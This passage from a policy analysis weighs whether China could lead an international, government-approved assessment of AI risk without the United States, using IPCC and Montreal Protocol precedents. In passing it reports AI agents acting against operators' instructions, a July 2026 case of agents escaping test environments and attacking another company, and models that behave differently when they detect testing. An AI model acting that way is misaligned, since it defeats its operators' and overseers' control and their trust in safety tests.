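Advice on which models are safe to adopt could make an assessment useful to developing countries. These countries worry about keeping AI under human control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants at the Bridgetown summit had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of shared chips, and the summit's final text asked for more investment in AI capacity. To win credit for helping these countries choose safe systems, China would have to let foreign experts test Chinese models and publish the bad results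 along with the good.

China would also hear some uncomfortable speeches about powerful countries like itself. According to the UN summary of a Security Council debate in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said a global framework should limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies" with immense power over everyone else.

### Pressing Washington

China's negotiators could bring an approved finding to the SI Dialogue, the US–China talks on AI, and ask why the United States will not accept what a hundred other governments have. Or China could leave the pressure to American allies, members of Congress and companies that want common standards, who could all cite a text that the US government had refused to discuss.

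The first method would probably backfire. The United States has far more computing power than China, so a finding that led everyone to slow down would set American companies back the most. An American official who saw China citing such a finding would suspect a trick, and not unreasonably. The second method looks better, but it works only if refusing harms the administration in some way. So far, ignoring the UN panel has done it no visible harm.

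There is very little evidence that Beijing plans to use science as leverage. According to PolicyCN's summary, one Chinese body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, does contrast an inclusive path through WAICO with an American one built on export controls and small exclusive groups, but this promotes WAICO more than it sets out such a plan. Xi's tone in Washington was conciliatory, and China agreed to private talks when it could have denounced the Americans in public. If China pressed hard, it would lose those talks, which are for now the only regular place where the two governments discuss AI risk.

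### Sentences China might and might not approve

China's willingness would depend heavily on the wording. The judgements below are rough guesses from its published positions and its behaviour at the IPCC.

| Possible sentence | Likely Chinese response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI should remain under human control | Approves at once | Xi says it himself, and it is not a finding |
| AI agents have acted against their operators' instructions | Probably approves | The best-known case is American |
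| Current methods cannot guarantee control of more capable systems | Could go either way | Agrees with Chinese experts' concerns, but undercuts official assurances |
| Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it for download | Probably resists | Casts doubt on a strategy that China promotes abroad |
| Governments lack independent access to developers' safety tests | Probably resists, unless it names no country | Invites questions about access to Chinese companies and state laboratories |

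The fourth sentence is true and hard to dispute. If an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could publish a warning but could not delete the copies people had downloaded. The conference called in the Shanghai statement for countries to develop open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner", and a Chinese delegation might try to get that phrase into the finding in place of its warning.

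An assessment without the United States could end up strict about the risks of closed American AI systems and vague about those of downloadable Chinese ones. European scientists who helped write it would object, but they could not stop governments from agreeing to delete findings about the risks of the Chinese systems.

Even at full strength, the third sentence would not bind the American government or American companies, which build most of the leading models. It might still matter inside China, where the government has far more direct power over developers than most governments have over theirs. If Beijing acted on a finding it had approved, the change would reach the world's second-largest AI industry. That would be worth having on its own, which supporters of an assessment that includes the United States sometimes forget. But Beijing might approve a finding without acting on it, since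 China has approved many IPCC summaries while continuing to build coal plants.

### Whether others would trust the result

If the approving body were WAICO, many governments would read its findings as Chinese policy. The European signatories named so far are Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, none of which belongs to the European Union. To Americans, a warning from that group about frontier models would sound like a complaint from countries that are behind in developing them.

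A UN host would make this suspicion easier to answer, because America's allies voted for the UN panel alongside China. If Japan and Britain approved the same sentence on loss of control as China, it would be unreasonable to call it Chinese propaganda, though some people in Washington still would. China could help by supporting a chair from another country and agreeing to publish every government's comments on the drafts. It would help most by accepting a passage that embarrassed it. The UN panel's warning about mass surveillance would be a good test, because readers would not suspect Beijing of writing it.

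There is little time left to get the UN to take on a government-approved assessment. Tanner and colleagues report that the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. Guterres wants governments to finish a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but he is about to leave office. A proposal for an assessment would need a sponsor soon, and China has not offered to sponsor one.

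### Whether Washington could adopt the findings later

Optimists can reasonably reply that a text approved by China and a hundred other countries remains usable even if the United States ignores it. A later president could endorse it, or US officials could copy its wording into an agreement with China without citing it.

States have often accepted findings that they did not help to approve. About a third of the IPCC's members sent nobody to the 2018 session that approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later nearly every country wanted to welcome the report. But most of the absent governments did not dispute the science, so the report was easy for them to accept.

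China's response to ozone depletion is a harder case to interpret. Scientists from the United States and other rich countries did most of the research showing that industrial chemicals were destroying ozone. China did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out those chemicals. It joined in 1991, the year after the treaty's members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' costs. The fund clearly mattered, although the evidence had also grown stronger by then.

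The closest precedent is the Glasgow Climate Pact, which the United States joined under President Biden three years after declining to endorse the IPCC's findings on 1.5°C of warming. In the pact, governments recognised that holding warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, a figure taken from the report the United States had not endorsed. Three days earlier, the United States and China had issued a joint climate declaration saying they were alarmed by the IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science. The two governments have therefore already cited a multilateral assessment in a bilateral text once.

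Two differences weaken the comparison. American delegates had attended the approval sessions for both of those IPCC reports, so accepting the reports did not mean accepting a text written without them. American acceptance also took a new president, and the next is not due until January 2029. By then, a 2027 finding that "current methods" are inadequate would probably describe methods no longer in use, whereas the physics of warming barely changed between 2018 and 2021.

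Governments drafting without the United States should prefer findings that will stay true for longer if they hope that it will sign later, even though these are less dramatic than a verdict on the whole field. A statement about a dated event, such as "In July 2026 AI agents escaped from their test environments and attacked another company", will be just as true in 2029. A conditional finding would also last, for instance that people cannot rely on a safety test if the model can tell that it is being tested.

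A swap also has some precedent. At the General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on capacity-building. Both resolutions stated aims rather than findings, and both governments joined before the Assembly adopted them. But a later US administration could offer a similar trade, supporting poorer countries' access to AI in exchange for a Chinese signature on a sentence about control.

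China may have a reason to withhold, for now, its agreement to a strong finding on loss of control. It has asked for looser chip controls for years, and that agreement is one of the few things for which an American president worried about AI might loosen them. If Beijing had already approved the finding in a UN meeting, it would have less to offer in return. No Chinese official has said this publicly, and Beijing may not see risk findings as something to trade. If it does, it would be hard to tell whether it was withholding approval to bargain or because it doubted the science.
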